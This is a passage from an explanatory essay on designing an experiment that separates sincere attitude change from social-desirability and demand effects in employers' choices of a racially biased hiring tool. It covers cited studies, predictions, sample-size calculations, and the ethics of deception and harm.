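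The form of the choice also affects the results. Researchers could offer employers a list of prices for Tool B and ask for a decision at each one. According to Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, image concerns inflate generosity more in a direct choice than in a price list when those concerns are weak, and less when they are strong. A price list might therefore show a larger audience effect than a direct choice would. Researchers should use the same method in every group.

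People who answer in private still feel pressure from self-image. An employer who hypothetically chooses Tool B can feel fair-minded without giving anything up. Bénabou and Henkel's review of research on self-image lists hypothetical bias, the gap between hypothetical and real choices, among the consequences of self-image. The difference between private and observed choices therefore measures only the pressure from social image, and the total pressure may be greater.

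The review also covers how people avoid uncomfortable information, which suggests a way to look for self-image concerns. The researchers could let some employers decide whether to see separate figures for Black and White workers before choosing a tool. Someone who wants the extra 50 cents without feeling unfair may prefer not to look. Others will skip the figures to save time, so the researchers should also measure how many people skip an equally long table on a harmless subject.

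### Asking again in disguise

The researchers could also add the obfuscated follow-up that Bursztyn and colleagues recommend. They would recruit a separate group and give half of them the passage in a first survey, without asking anyone about hiring tools. A week later, they would give the whole group an apparently unrelated survey that includes the hypothetical choice between Tool A and Tool B.

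Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Beliefs About Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, used a design similar to the proposed one. In their main experiment, 1,382 Americans read about a study in which researchers had sent employers identical résumés with typically White or Black names. The researchers had to send ten résumés with White names for each callback. Participants guessed the number for Black names, and half then learned that it was 15. Participants then chose six times between a $5 donation to a civil rights organisation and an amount for themselves, from $0 to $5. One of the six choices, selected at random, was carried out. Participants also rated their support for three policies, such as preferring qualified Black candidates over equally qualified White ones.

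Among people who had guessed 15 or fewer, the information increased donations by 0.16 standard deviations but hardly changed support for the policies. Social desirability would more naturally produce stronger support in words than in money. But donations and policy ratings measure different things because, as Haaland and Roth point out, a donation costs money and also depends on how effective people think the organisation is. The choice between two tools avoids that second difference, because everyone judges the same tools.

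The second experiment used a disguised follow-up. The first survey gave half of its 2,075 participants the information but left out the policy questions, so that people would be less likely to connect it with the follow-up. About a week later, participants received a generic invitation to a five-minute survey with a different layout. It asked about investment and religion before the policies, and 1,720 people completed it.

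Support for the policies still had not risen. Among Republicans who had guessed 15 or fewer, it fell by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Haaland and Roth urge caution, because this group was small and the main experiment showed no such fall. One explanation they consider is that similar Republicans in the main experiment felt unable to express very low support immediately after reading about discrimination. If so, social desirability bias hid a real fall in support in that experiment.

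In another experiment, reported in *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, Haaland and Roth (2019) showed some of their 3,130 American participants research finding that immigration had not harmed the labour market. Support for low-skilled immigration rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in a disguised follow-up. Participants could also sign one of two real petitions on the White House website, either to raise the annual limit on a type of temporary work visa from 66,000 to 99,000 or to lower it to 33,000. Offering both gave participants less reason to think the researchers favoured one side. The information affected signatures as well as stated views.

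### What each explanation predicts

The effect of the passage is the increase in the share of people who choose Tool B after reading it. The table shows what should happen to this effect.

| What is at work | When the choice becomes real | When others will hear about it | In a disguised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincere change:** the passage changes attitudes | The effect remains, although cost may alter its size | Little change | The effect remains unless it fades with time |
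| **Social desirability:** the passage adds pressure to look fair | The effect shrinks, because looking fair now costs money | The effect grows | The effect mostly disappears |
| **Demand:** people do what they think the researchers want | The effect shrinks, because pleasing the researchers now costs money | Little change, because the researchers see the choice either way | The effect mostly disappears |
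| **Cost:** Tool B is more expensive | Fewer people choose Tool B with or without the passage, and the effect may shrink or grow | No change | No change, because the choice is hypothetical |

If the passage increases choices of Tool B by 4 points in private and 14 points in front of an audience, social desirability would be the best explanation for the difference. If the increase is about 10 points in every condition, including the disguised follow-up, the passage has probably changed people's minds.

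The effect of self-image is harder to identify because, like a demand effect, it could shrink when the choice becomes real and stay the same when an audience is added. To separate the two, the researchers could tell some participants that they expect most people to choose Tool A, as de Quidt and colleagues did with other tasks. If this makes no difference, a demand effect becomes a less likely explanation.

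The passage might also have no effect on either private or observed choices. The researchers could still learn something by comparing the two among people who did not read it. If 50% choose Tool B in private and 65% choose it in front of an audience, people are under pressure to look fair even without a reminder of historical discrimination.

### How many participants would it need?

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To compare two groups, they need approximately this many people in each:

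n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares choosing Tool B with and without the passage, and d is the difference between them. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If both shares are near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference then requires 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 people per group.

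Comparing the passage's effect on hypothetical choices with its effect on real ones involves four groups, and the random error in each adds to the error in the comparison. This doubles the term in brackets to 1, so each group needs 784 people, or 3,136 in total.

The proposed experiment has eight combinations of passage, stakes and audience, with 392 people in each. To compare hypothetical and real choices, the researchers can merge the private and observed groups, which gives them the four groups of 784. To study the effect of the audience, they can merge the hypothetical and real groups instead, so both comparisons use all 3,136 people.

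| What the researchers want to know | Difference to detect | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage change choices? | 10 points | 784 |
| Does its effect differ between hypothetical and real choices? | 10 points | 3,136 |
| The same | 7.5 points | 5,576 |
| The same | 5 points | 12,544 |
| Does its effect differ between hypothetical and real choices in each of two racial groups? | 10 points in each | 6,272 |
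| Does that difference itself vary between the two racial groups? | 10 points | 12,544 |

Even 3,136 people may be too few. If the passage increases hypothetical choices of Tool B by 10 percentage points, the difference between its effects on hypothetical and real choices will be 10 points only if it has no effect on real choices. If it increases real choices by 5 points, the difference is also 5 points, and the researchers need four times as many people to detect it.

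Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, recommend samples large enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which takes about 700 people per group. For a choice that about half of participants make, that effect is 7.5 percentage points, so the 10-point target is less strict than their recommended minimum.

The disguised follow-up needs its own participants. At the return rate in Haaland and Roth's second experiment, researchers would have to recruit about 950 people to end up with 784. That is enough to detect a 10-point effect of the passage a week later, but a comparison with the immediate private answers would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

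Testing racial groups separately matters because their reactions could cancel out, as they almost did in the hiring study. In that study's ratings of distributive fairness, the groups' reactions differed by about 0.44 standard deviations. An equally large difference in tool choices would be about 22 percentage points, and detecting it would take around 660 people. Testing whether such a difference appears in hypothetical choices but disappears in real ones would take about 2,650 people. Both sample sizes are optimistic because first studies often overestimate the effects they find.

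Testing each group separately would also show whose answers are distorted. If only White employers change their answers depending on the audience, social desirability could explain their part of the split but not the rest. The researchers should recruit enough Black and Asian employers for these tests, which would bring the total, including White employers, to 9,408.

### Deception, harm and preregistration

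The researchers can hide their hypothesis without lying, as long as the workers, accuracy figures, bonuses and video call are all real. A disguised follow-up is more troubling, because people agree to the second survey without knowing it belongs to the first. The researchers should explain the connection afterwards and let participants withdraw their answers. Haaland and Roth obtained approval from ethics boards at Oxford and the Norwegian School of Economics.

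The proposal would also do some harm. With Tool A, Black workers would receive 30% of the bonuses instead of 50%, so each real choice of Tool A would shift an average of 40 cents from Black to White workers. If half of the 1,568 real employers chose it, Black workers would lose about $314 in total, or $1.57 each. These sums are small, but the researchers would be knowingly paying people through a racially biased tool. They would need ethical approval, legal advice and the workers' informed consent.

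If employers know that the workers will be compensated afterwards, their choice no longer has real consequences for the workers. If the researchers hide the compensation, they mislead the employers. The researchers could instead use past records, as Green and Chen did with defendants whose cases had ended. Nobody would be harmed, but only the employer's own money would be at stake.

A natural field experiment, in which people do not know they are taking part, would be harder to justify. A company would have to let its recruiters use a tool it knew would disadvantage Black applicants. Researchers should not arrange that, because applicants could miss out on real jobs.

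Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main comparisons, racial categories, rules for excluding participants, and how they would interpret each possible pattern of results. Otherwise, with so many groups, they could find some difference by chance and build an explanation around it. Haaland and Roth (2017), in *Beliefs about Racial Discrimination*, published a plan that included both self-reported and behavioural measures of support for affirmative action. They also decided in advance to compare Republicans with everyone else, partly because this let them use every respondent. Using a stricter significance level to allow for two main comparisons would raise the proposed experiment's required sample from 3,136 to about 3,800.

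### What can a team do with only a survey?

A disguised follow-up is probably the best option for a team that cannot pay for real choices. It needs no bonuses or video calls and can reuse the original survey's fairness statements. If the effect of the passage disappears, though, the researchers will not know whether people had exaggerated at first or had sincerely changed their minds and then forgotten what they read.

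An even cheaper test is to ask a separate group which answer other people would approve of, much as Brownback and colleagues did with their raters. Half of them would read the passage first. About 126 people are enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation in the perceived norm. Even if the passage does not change the perceived norm, it could still make people care more about that norm.

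The team could also let respondents donate part of their payment, as Haaland and Roth did, or randomly add a forgiving introduction to the fairness questions. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest keeping the introduction under 25 words and avoiding moral terms such as "responsible". If the passage has a smaller effect among people who see the introduction, social pressure may have inflated the effect, although the introduction could also invite milder answers.
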